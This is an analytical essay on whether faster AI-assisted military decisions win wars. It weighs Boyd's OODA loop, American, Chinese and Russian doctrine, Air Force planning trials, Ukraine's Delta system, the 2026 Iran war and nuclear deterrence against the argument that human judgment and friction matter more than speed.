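# Does faster military decision-making with AI give a decisive advantage in war?

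## What decision advantage means and who expects it from AI

Decision advantage is a military force's ability to understand a situation, decide and act sooner or better than its opponent. Since the late 2010s, officials, officers and technology companies in the United States, China and Russia have argued that artificial intelligence will provide it. They reason that software can sift sensor data, pair weapons with targets and compare plans in seconds or minutes, while a human staff needs hours. Many of them also expect the side that decides faster to win.

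It is less clear what decision advantage would win, because people use "decisive" for three different results. A method can be decisive in an engagement, a single fight such as a duel between two aircraft or two gun batteries. It can be decisive in a campaign, a series of engagements through which a force pursues a military objective over weeks or months, such as taking a region or keeping an invasion fleet off a coast. Or it can settle a war, so that one government accepts terms it had refused or loses the means to go on. Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. American forces won most of their large engagements in Vietnam, and South Vietnam still fell. Evidence that AI wins gun duels is therefore not enough to show that it would settle a war.

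Much of the debate concerns the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. For example, a drone camera picks up a vehicle, an analyst confirms what it is and where, a staff officer chooses a weapon and checks the rules of engagement, a battery fires, and the drone films the target again. Software can greatly shorten some of these steps but barely shorten others. If a program recommends a strike in ten seconds but approval takes an hour, the chain still takes more than an hour. Most of the software is for decision support, which means it sorts information and recommends targets or courses of action (proposed plans for a task) but leaves the formal decision to a person.

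Speed, tempo and timing are also different things. Speed is how quickly a step is completed, so a battery that cuts its response from ten minutes to two has gained speed. Tempo is measured against the enemy. The US Army's definition, reproduced in The Five Coat Consulting Group's *Tempo*, is "the relative speed and rhythm of military operations" with respect to the enemy. A brigade that attacks again before the defenders have re-formed has gained tempo, even if both sides are slow. Timing is the choice of moment, and good timing can mean waiting, as when an ambush party holds its fire until the whole column is in range. In *Shaping and Adapting*, a paper he wrote as a US Marine Corps major, Paul Tremblay complained that military training had drifted away from relative speed and effectiveness towards absolute speed and efficiency.

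### Boyd's loop

The theory behind most of these expectations comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. He spent much of his retirement giving briefings on why armies win and lose, which Air University Press published as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). He described decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA).

Suppose two jets meet. The first pilot observes where the other aircraft is, how fast it is moving and how much fuel is left. The pilot then orients, using training and experience of past fights to judge whether the opponent is turning to attack or trying to get away. The pilot decides to break left, and acts by moving the controls. The loop starts again when the pilot observes the opponent's reaction. If the first pilot can finish a loop while the second is still answering the previous manoeuvre, the second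 pilot is responding to an out-of-date picture, and the next response comes even later. The historian Martin van Creveld compared the loser to a chess player who gets one move for every two of the opponent's.

Boyd's favourite case was the Korean War. American F-86 pilots reportedly shot down ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for every F-86 lost, although the MiG climbed and accelerated better. Stephen Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* reconstructs Boyd's explanation, which credited two features of the F-86. Its bubble canopy let the pilot see more, which helped observation and orientation, and its hydraulic controls let the pilot switch quickly between manoeuvres and so act on decisions sooner.

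Later research has weakened this example. Robinson had accepted the ten-to-one figure in an earlier book and withdrew it after Michael Hankins, another writer on Boyd, pointed out the error. The newer histories that Robinson cites put the overall ratio between 1.1 and 8.2 MiGs per F-86. Some MiGs crashed because the aircraft became unstable at very high speed, and American pilots caught many others taking off or landing rather than in duels. The most informative estimates are from the historians Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson, who put the ratio at 1.4 to one against two elite Soviet divisions and about nine to one against everyone else. The same two types of aircraft met in both cases, so canopies and controls cannot explain the gap. Differences in training and experience can explain it, and Boyd treats both as part of orientation.

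### Faster, or better oriented?

In his briefings, Boyd treats speed as a way to confuse the enemy. He is popularly read as saying that the side that goes through its decision loop faster wins, and the briefings give that reading some support. On one slide he advises pilots and commanders to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries", and on another he recommends compressing one's own time while stretching out the enemy's. But on the first slide he adds that it is "better yet" to get inside the adversary's loop, because the adversary will then be unable to form a picture that matches events.

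A rival reading puts orientation at the centre. Chet Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, points out that Boyd never drew the four-step circle found in textbooks. Boyd's only diagram of the loop, from the mid-1990s, has a large orientation box with an arrow running straight to action. The arrow means that people who share an understanding of the situation can act without stopping to make an explicit decision. Richards also argues that Boyd wanted an irregular rhythm, in which a commander does what the enemy expects for long enough to fix the enemy's attention, then springs the surprise very fast. Simply going round the loop as quickly as possible would not produce this rhythm.

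Richards maintains that Boyd never claimed that going through any loop faster gives a decisive advantage. That seems a little too strong, given the slides. Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer who wrote the standard study of Boyd, is more careful in a passage reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015). He grants that Boyd often suggested "out-looping" the opponent. But someone can react very fast to each event and still be surprised by every one, because the reactions have taught them nothing about the opponent. *Speed versus Quickness*, on the blog Slightly East of New, describes an invented case in which side B has the faster loop but side A can follow B's thinking. A keeps the initiative, at least as long as it presses that advantage.

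Some soldiers doubt that the OODA loop describes armies. Jim Storr, a British officer whom Richards cites, calculated that one loop should take a division 36 hours or more, with at least 12 for planning and about 24 for execution. Yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr concluded that units observe, orient and act all the time but make decisions only occasionally, and that "there is no OODA loop". Richards accepts that this refutes the circular version of the loop, but thinks it doesn't refute Boyd's own diagram.

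The disagreement matters for AI because the two readings lead to different decisions about what to buy. Any software that saves time is worth having if the goal is to cycle faster, but if orientation matters most, software helps only when it improves a commander's understanding or worsens the enemy's. Michael Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, worries that automation will hand orientation, the step Boyd cared about most, to opaque programs trained on past data. People would reach an interpretation sooner but be less able to tell whether to believe it.

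Owen Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, made the fullest case against using the loop as a guide to military AI. Daniels, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that advises the US government, allowed that a consistent edge in reacting quickly could prove decisive. The objections are to treating that edge as the main thing AI offers:

- A quick decision can be a bad one, and it can also be a sound one at the wrong moment. A force that races through its own loop may lose touch with what the enemy is doing, when it would have gained more by waiting for the point of greatest comparative advantage.
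- The loop may not scale. Boyd's pilot faced one opponent with a limited set of inputs. A whole force contains many people in many loops that run at different paces and depend on one another, and the number of weak points grows with its size. If the enemy has corrupted what the force sees, acting faster spreads the damage.
- Talk of "outpacing" the enemy's loop assumes that the enemy thinks as we do and has similar information.

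The point about scale matters because "decisive" has different senses. It is consistent with Boyd's account of the duel, but it casts doubt on extending that account to a campaign.

### What American advocates claim

Official American doctrine treats decision advantage as deciding both sooner and better. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), subtitled "Accelerating Decision Advantage", aims at five outcomes, according to a Joint Base San Antonio news item: better awareness of the battlefield, adaptive planning, kill chains that are "fast, precise and resilient", dependable supply and efficient administration. Only the outcome for kill chains mentions speed, alongside precision and resilience.

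The tone had changed by 9 January 2026, when Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" force in a memorandum for the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department is now called. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Most of the passage is about how quickly the department learns, adopts and fields AI, rather than how quickly it makes decisions in battle. The memorandum elsewhere requires that the department be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A project called Agent Network covers battlefield decisions. It is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The press release, the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military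 AI Dominance*, blurs the two kinds of speed, although an army could buy software quickly and still decide slowly, or the reverse. It promises systems that will "guarantee decision superiority" and quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael as saying, "Speed defines victory in the AI era".

Five years earlier, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it, made a broader argument in its *Final Report* (2021). The commission expected battlefield advantage to depend less on the size and armament of forces and more on data, connectivity, computing power and algorithms. It warned that a country defending itself without AI against an enemy operating at machine speed was inviting disaster. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which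 sell computing services to the government.

Serving and retired officers differ in how much advantage they expect from speed. In remarks that the website OODA Loop transcribed, General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that a faster decision loop often, but "not always", gives a decisive advantage. His examples were Napoleon, who issued orders at two in the morning, and the German blitzkrieg. In the personal essay *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Elise Annett (2026), a fellow at the National Defense University, expects differences in decision-making capability and speed to "prove to be decisive". Annett also calls for ways to measure the quality of decisions, which suggests that speed alone is not enough.

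The boldest version is "hyperwar". John Allen, a retired Marine general who commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan, and the entrepreneur Amir Husain put the term forward in their article "On Hyperwar" (2017). They defined it, in words that the American Security Project quotes, as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the loop. Husain and Allen, in *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting to the reality*, an extract from a later book, give the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

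1. People decide slowly, can attend to only a few things at once, and tire.
2. Software does not tire, and copies of it are cheap, so a force can have an almost unlimited supply of tactical, operational and strategic decisions.
3. With that supply it can coordinate many sensors and weapons at once, mass them at a point where the enemy cannot reinforce in time, strike, and disperse.
4. A force that can do this again and again can neutralise a much larger one.

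This argument is better than "faster is better" because it explains how speed helps, which is by creating local superiority. Only its last step extends the claim from engagements to campaigns, and that step assumes the enemy cannot adapt between blows or do the same thing back. Allen and Husain used this argument in the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power* to predict that population would matter less to military strength and that small, rich states would gain. According to the article's author notes, Husain founded and ran SparkCognition, an AI company, and Allen sat on its board.

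In *The Kill Chain* (2020), Christian Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, described the kill chain as understanding what is happening, deciding what to do and acting to achieve an objective. Brose argued that the United States had spent decades buying ships, aircraft and vehicles when it should have been buying the ability to complete that sequence, and that China had meanwhile studied how to break American kill chains. Brose proposed large networks of cheaper, more autonomous machines that could complete many kill chains at once and keep going after losses, so the argument relies on numbers and resilience as well as speed. Brose was by then an executive at Anduril, which sells autonomous weapons and the software that connects them. Palantir, whose software helps staffs find and select targets, has a similar commercial interest in this argument.

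Although Microsoft supported the series it appeared in, The Strategist's *AI in theatre* (2025) qualifies its claim that AI can compress decisions "from hours to seconds". It says that speed alone guarantees nothing if the enemy has jammed the satellites or poisoned the data. According to the article, the fastest side wins "the initiative", which is much less than winning the war.

### Chinese and Russian versions

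Chinese military writers expect "intelligentized" warfare to follow today's networked, "informationized" warfare. China's 2019 defence white paper described it as on the horizon. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American analyst Elsa Kania brought to Western attention a prediction made by some Chinese strategists, among them Chen Hanghui of the army's command college. They predicted that combat would become too fast for human minds, so commanders would have to leave most decisions to machines. This idea is similar to hyperwar, which appeared at about the same time.

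Speed is only part of the Chinese theory. Chinese writers tend to describe war as a confrontation between whole systems, in which the aim is to paralyse the enemy's command networks, sensors and supply. That is more like Boyd's attack on orientation than a race to decide faster. China also has a domestic motive for using AI. Its military press has complained for years of the "five incapables", a list of officers' failings that includes being unable to judge a situation or make operational decisions. Software that recommends decisions looks attractive to an army with that worry.

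The worry about weak commanders is also a reason for caution about AI, since they are poorly placed to notice when the software is wrong. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that their authors doubted the army had enough good combat data, or networks and sensors that would survive an attack. They also questioned whether commanders could trust systems they did not understand, and some feared that AI would make escalation harder to control.

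Russian thinking draws on older Soviet work on automating command. By the early 1980s Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, was promoting what Soviet officers called the reconnaissance-strike complex, a single system of sensors, automated command posts and long-range precision weapons built to hit a target before it moved. Russian officers still write about shortening the time between finding a target and striking it, and in 2014 the defence ministry opened a National Defence Management Centre in Moscow to gather information from across the armed forces in one place. Russian military writers discuss AI mainly as a way to process information and prepare options for a commander sooner.

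The Soviet writers V. V. Druzhinin and D. S. Kontorov, in *Concept, Algorithm, Decision* (1972), wanted computers to take over calculation so that commanders had more time for creative work. They did not expect a machine to supply the concept of an operation. Soviet work on reflexive control gives a more unsettling reason to doubt that speed is enough. The mathematician Vladimir Lefebvre began to develop this theory in the 1960s. It concerns feeding an opponent information chosen so that the opponent freely makes the decision one wants. A commander who decides quickly on the basis of such information only does what the enemy wants sooner.

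## The argument that faster decisions win wars, tested on exercises and recent wars

To get from faster decisions to a won war, an advocate needs four premises:

1. AI shortens military decisions without making them worse.
2. Deciding is what holds forces back, so quicker decisions bring quicker action.
3. The enemy can neither match the gain nor blunt it.
4. Gains in battle add up to victory.

Few advocates spell out all four, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

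### Speed and quality in the Air Force trials

The best public evidence on AI planning comes from three US Air Force trials in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). They compared software with human staff at battle management, the work of matching aircraft, weapons and sensors to tasks during a fight. After DASH-1, the Air Force reported that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

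In the DASH-2 exercise, planners had to work out how to strike a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available. Human staff wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times the human rate. But Major General Robert Claude admitted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that some of the AI plans would not have worked. He described subtle errors, such as the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

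Such errors reduce the time saved, because someone with expertise has to find them. If an officer needed two minutes to check each of the ten plans, for example, the check would take 20 minutes, longer than the human staff spent writing three plans. Claude attributed the errors to the developers having only two weeks to write their software, and expected later versions to make fewer.

The tools did better in DASH-3 that September. According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, human staff took about 19 minutes and only 48% of their courses of action were viable, while the software took less than a minute and the best tool reached 97%.

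That gap probably overstates what the software would add to an experienced staff. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team behind the trials, gave several reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' training, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked from unclassified approximations of the real data, after reading about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing material. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and reworked the written guidance so that its program could process them.

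The comparison has two further problems. It sets the best of several tools against an overall human result, and the official article gives no average for the software. The simulation also largely left out weather, the source of Claude's example in DASH-2, and organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand.

On the other hand, real wars also confront staffs with unfamiliar problems, and people under pressure forget what they have read. Ohlund's team wanted that stress in the trial, and the software performed better than people under it. The tools also date from 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to what newer models can do. For narrow tactical planning with clean data, AI seems able to be much faster and no worse. The trials give much less support for extending that to a whole campaign, where the data are dirtier and "viable" is too low a standard because a workable plan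 can still be a bad one.

### How much of the kill chain is deciding?

The Air Force team divides making an executable plan into 13 steps, and the DASH-3 tools performed one of them. Approval, movement and the weapon's flight all come after the plan is made.

Suppose a hypothetical strike takes 120 minutes from first sighting to explosion, including 19 minutes of planning. If software cuts planning to one minute, the strike takes 102 minutes, a saving of 15%. In general, making a step *s* times faster cuts the total time by a fraction *p*(1 − 1/*s*), where *p* is the step's share of the original total. Here *p* is 19/120 and *s* is 19. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Even instant planning would save less than 16%, because the other 101 minutes would remain.

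Faster decisions save far more time where most of the delay comes from waiting for a decision. Ukraine's 8th Corps says that a scout's target report used to climb the chain of command and wait for a decision, sometimes for three days, by which time the target had often moved. Now, a software module called Target Hub lists the friendly units able to strike as soon as the scout enters the target, and a commander can assign one within minutes, according to Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* (2026). The figures are the corps's own, but its explanation for the delay is plausible. An American who served with the US assistance group for Ukraine gives the same explanation in Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, writing that each handoff between headquarters adds time and another chance to lose context.

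So deciding can be the slowest step. But most of the time Ukraine saved seems to come from a shared map and from letting lower-level units act on it. An army could do both with very little AI. If it bought the AI without changing who may approve a strike, most of the delay would remain.

### Ukraine and an enemy that adapts

Target Hub is part of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, which combines drone video, sensor reports and other intelligence into one live picture. In *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, a battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps says that it once took at least 20 minutes from reporting an enemy position to firing the first artillery rounds, and now takes three to five. According to a Business Insider report reposted by JL (2025) in *Ukraine's Digital Battle Mgmt Tool Can Spot, Target, Strike In 2 Minutes*, the time from spotting to striking is often under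 two minutes.

Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, concludes, "The faster your kill chain, the more likely you're to win." The rise in successful strikes seems to support this. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* reports that confirmed drone hits recorded in Ukraine's Delta combat system, including enemy drones shot down, rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June.

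The front line has moved far less. CSIS figures reproduced by Small Wars Journal (2026) show that Russian troops advanced about 15 metres a day towards and through Chasiv Yar between February 2024 and January 2026, and 23 metres a day around Kupiansk. Near Huliaipole, they advanced 297 metres a day in late 2025, when Ukraine already had its faster kill chain. Across the whole front, Russia took 13.2 square kilometres a day in 2025.

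Then the advance slowed. Russia gained 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2026, against 9.76 in the same months of 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026). The 2026 figure leaves out areas that small groups of Russian soldiers had infiltrated but did not control. With those areas included, the rate up to 21 May was about 4.6 square kilometres a day, still less than half the earlier pace. In April, Russia lost more ground than it took.

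The timing fits the idea that speed helps, since Ukraine had made Delta compulsory for all its units in August 2025. But the institute credits Delta mainly with improving commanders' awareness and planning, and it gives several other causes:

- a new corps structure for the Ukrainian army
- a long campaign against Russian air defences
- attack drones with a range of 150 kilometres
- Russian troops' loss of access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

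It also describes Ukrainian staffs taking time to prepare the ground before they attack. That looks more like good orientation and timing than an effort to decide faster. As of May 2026, neither army could break through the front and move large formations into the space behind it.

Three kinds of adaptation help explain why such short kill chains have not produced a breakthrough. One is dispersal. Within 15 to 25 kilometres of the front, drones threaten anything that moves, so neither army can gather the troops and vehicles needed to break through. Russian infantry instead creep forward in groups of one to three, using cover such as cellars and tree lines. A three-minute strike that once might have caught a company now kills one or two soldiers. Even so, Ukrainian drone operators quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold*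 say that only one in fifteen of these infiltrators survives.

Jamming disrupts the radio links that a short kill chain depends on. A drone pilot who loses the video feed cannot confirm a target or steer towards it, however quickly the software assigned it. Both armies therefore fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect, but the cable can snag and limits the drone's range.

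Finally, each side copies the other. Russia's Rubikon drone centre worked out in 2025 how to hit Ukrainian supply vehicles far behind the front, and Ukraine responded by hunting Rubikon's operators. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that Russia stepped up its strikes in January 2026 after fitting Starlink terminals to large numbers of drones. SpaceX then cut off Russian users. Bondar says Russia is now building its own equivalent of Delta. The institute expects Ukraine's current advantage to last only until Russian innovation catches up.

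The war in Ukraine is therefore good evidence that a shorter kill chain wins engagements, and some evidence that it helps a defender hold a front. It is also evidence against the premise that the enemy cannot match or reduce the gain, at least when the enemy is a large industrial state with time to learn.

### Iran and the step from targets to victory

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is a better test of whether battlefield gains lead to victory, because one side was overwhelmingly better at finding and hitting targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets and killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei within the first 24 hours, and had struck 13,000 targets after a month. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

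Palantir's Maven Smart System supported much of this work. It combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture, ranked targets, and suggested a unit and weapon to strike each one. After a strike, it could process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said such tools let American leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

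Iran's reaction did not depend on speed. Since 2005 its Revolutionary Guards had organised what they called a mosaic defence, in which local commanders can fight on after losing their superiors. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, argue that this structure let the regime survive long enough to move the contest to the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. There Iran only had to persuade shipowners and insurers that the passage was unsafe, which it could do with mines, missiles, drones and threats, without beating the US Navy.

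Neda Bolourchi writes for the Modern War Institute that ship movements through the strait fell by 81% within a day of the first attacks, and that by 12 March tanker traffic was down about 92% on the week before the war. Destroying more radar stations did little to change insurers' assessment of the risk.

Iran also had cheap weapons that were expensive to shoot down. A Shahed drone costs about $35,000 and a Patriot interceptor $3.4 million, roughly 97 times as much. The United States and its partners fired more than 1,700 Patriots in the first 16 days, according to Boot's *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*. In CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, Mark Cancian and Chris Park estimate that the United States used about half its stock of Patriot and THAAD interceptors and of a new ground-launched missile, and about a third of its Tomahawk cruise missiles. They think enough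 remained for any plausible course of the Iran war, and they blame the low stocks partly on decades of low purchases. But contractors will need at least three years to replace the Tomahawks, Patriots and THAADs, according to an analysis reported by AP (2026), and American forces would want all three in a war with China.

The interceptor shortage depended on how much Iran fired, not on AI targeting. But AI targeting can affect the supply of strike missiles, because a force that finds targets faster can also use up its best weapons faster.

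The two governments signed a memorandum in June that was meant to lead to peace, but they kept exchanging strikes. On 12 July American forces began a new wave of strikes after Iran declared the strait closed. Two weeks later Cooper recommended a halt. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, reports that American forces had hit most of the targets set for the two-week campaign around the strait, while about 20% of those identified for the original war remained. O'Connor's account is less precise and could suggest that the United States had almost no targets left anywhere in Iran. Cooper saw no purpose in continuing the limited strikes unless the president chose to resume the larger war. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had meanwhile warned about the shortage of interceptors.

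By mid-November the war was a stalemate. Nakhoul and Irish (2026) report in *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* that President Trump had become convinced more bombing would not change the outcome and was relying on a naval blockade instead. Iran was under heavy economic pressure but would not accept American terms on its nuclear programme. Michael Schmitt (2026), in *The Iran War*, judges that the United States has won nearly every engagement but is losing the war. That judgment may be premature, since neither government has good options, but they had still not reached a settlement in late November.

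Advocates of speed can reasonably reply that the software worked militarily but politicians used it for the wrong purpose. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely performed as programmed, and Cooper reported that the July strikes had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships. On this view, the targeting system is not to blame for its users' decision to try to change a regime's behaviour from the air, or for their failure to plan for the closure of Hormuz.

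On this reply, the claim that faster decisions win engagements still holds, apart from errors such as the strike on a school in Minab on the first day, but the claim that they win wars does not. If fast targeting settles a war only when force can achieve the political aims, the outcome depends in large part on those aims. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. A fast-rising count of destroyed targets makes that mistake easier because it looks like progress.

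Even so, one war is not enough to isolate AI's effect, because nobody can rerun it with the same aircraft, intelligence and missiles but without Maven. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had already followed the pattern of Vietnam, so the Iranian outcome may reflect an old American problem that AI did not cause or fix. The 1,000 targets on the opening day are also weak evidence for AI, since air superiority and months of intelligence work could account for much of that number. The war does show that very fast targeting, even combined with command of the air, can fail to settle a war.

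### Could a large enough lead be decisive?

The wars in Ukraine and Iran provide evidence about AI that helps people do familiar military work faster. But the strongest form of the claim is that a state with far superior AI, perhaps the first to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do nearly all intellectual work as well as people), could gain a lead that no rival can counter.

On this argument, a state could run huge numbers of AI systems as researchers, which would improve the AI further and widen the state's lead. It could then use them for cyber attack, weapons design and manufacturing. A rival that needed two years to copy each advance would always be copying something obsolete. If this is right, the premise that the enemy has no time to adapt would hold, although it fails in Ukraine.

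Several writers took the possibility seriously in 2025 and 2026. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that a state that alone had AI far beyond human ability could gain a strategic monopoly on power. They expected rivals to sabotage any project to build such AI before it succeeded. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the research organisation RAND gave the example of a cyber attack so thorough that the victim could not strike back in kind. They treated this as a possibility to prepare for and did not forecast it.

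The usual reply is that nuclear weapons limit what any lead can achieve. A state that is losing badly can still threaten to destroy its opponent's cities if some of its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. In "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that AI is unlikely to remove that threat. An attacker would have to find submarines in the open ocean and mobile launchers on land at nearly the same moment, or intercept almost every missile fired in return. The defender could use decoys, jamming and its own AI, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation.

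Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If the chance for each submarine rises to 99%, the chance of destroying all ten is still about 90%. A single surviving submarine could carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities, so even at 99% the attacker faces a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe.

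That sum assumes independence, but a breakthrough in detecting submarines, or an intrusion into the network that carries their orders, could defeat all ten at once. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that very powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines, influence the people who operate nuclear weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. Nobody outside government can estimate these probabilities well. But the attacker's leaders would need enough confidence in the breakthrough to risk their own cities on it without a full test, which is a much higher standard than having better AI.

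For now, the nuclear reply seems the stronger one when the threat is outright conquest of a nuclear power. It doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector. It is also weaker when the stakes are lower, because few governments would risk their own destruction over a disabled satellite, a blockaded island or a slow loss of markets and allies. A state with a very large lead in AI could use it to do all of these things without making a nuclear threat believable.

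## The argument that judgment and friction matter more than speed

Some critics think that speed leaves the hardest part of a military decision untouched. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer, set out the fullest version of this objection in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) and developed it in a journal article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction, as they use the word, means filling in missing information, so it covers recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting where the tank will be tomorrow. Judgment means deciding which outcomes are worth seeking and what errors would cost. Their argument has four steps:

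1. Machine learning makes prediction faster, better and cheaper.
2. A prediction is useful only to people who have good data and know what they want. When a product gets cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it, as cheap bread sells more butter. Cheap prediction therefore makes good data and clear judgment more valuable.
3. Both are scarce in war. Enemies hide and deceive, conditions change, and officers, politicians and allies disagree about aims.
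4. So an army that relies more on AI will depend more on human judgment, including that of junior soldiers, who will have more predictions to act on.

Goldfarb and Lindsay don't apply this equally to all military work. They expect the best use of AI to vary with the data and the goals:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Automate (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
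| **Difficult judgments** | Combine people and software (intelligence, planning) | Rely on people (strategy, command) |

They also expected enemies to adapt. If software gets good at solving one problem, a clever opponent will create a different one, perhaps by corrupting the data or by trying to influence public opinion and alliances. Wars could then become longer and less decisive. Iran's shift to the Strait of Hormuz fits that forecast, although weaker states were changing how wars were fought long before AI.

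### Friction and orientation

The older reason to expect trouble comes from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who used "friction" in *On War* (1832) for the accidents, errors, fatigue and uncertainty that make simple things hard in war. He compared it to a journey in which a traveller expects to cover the last two stages before nightfall, but finds bad roads, no fresh horses and a dark night, and is glad to reach any lodging at all. An army involves many more people than such a journey, and any of them can cause a delay.

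Software removes some of this friction. A shared digital map, for example, can replace a chain of radio messages that somebody might mishear. But software also creates new friction, because staffs have to connect incompatible systems, negotiate access to data and correct faulty settings, often while under attack.

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen draws on Clausewitz to argue that orientation in Boyd's loop requires building a new picture when the old one fails, while machine learning extrapolates from past data. Extrapolation works poorly in war because, as Clausewitz stressed, the enemy reacts. Johnson doubts that armies can avoid the problem by automating only small tactical decisions. A local strike can have strategic effects, and an error in tightly linked systems can spread before anyone can correct it.

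Johnson seems to disagree with Goldfarb and Lindsay, who treat orientation as a kind of prediction that software can increasingly do. Part of the disagreement is about what "orientation" means. Goldfarb and Lindsay use it to mean recognising a pattern, while Johnson also uses it to mean noticing that the pattern no longer fits.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by the monitoring group Airwars, reports that during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, software from the Pentagon's Project Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the people using the software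 misunderstood what it had correctly detected.

Johnson's case is weaker where he argues that machines cannot predict outcomes in such conditions. Human commanders often can't either, so the useful comparison is between their errors and the software's.

### What a faster prediction leaves open

As an illustration, suppose an officer must decide whether to strike a truck that may be a missile launcher. Let *p* be the probability that it is one, *B* the benefit of hitting a real launcher, and *C* the cost of hitting something else, such as a civilian lorry. On average, striking is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. This is positive only if

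*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If a wrong strike would do as much harm as a correct one would do good, an officer should strike only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. If it would do nine times as much harm, the chance must be above 90%. When software puts the probability at 80%, the officer should therefore strike in the first case and hold fire in the second. Getting that estimate in a second instead of an hour doesn't help anyone judge how much harm a wrong strike would do. That depends, for instance, on how much weight a government gives to foreign civilians' lives, or whether an ally would leave the coalition over a mistake.

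Speed does matter if the target may escape. Suppose the officer can keep watching until the truck's identity is certain, but has a 50% chance of losing it in the meantime. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × *B*, or 0.4*B*. Striking at once is worth 0.6*B* if *C* equals *B*, but it loses *B* if *C* is nine times *B*. The better choice depends on how much harm a mistaken strike would do, even though the prediction is the same.

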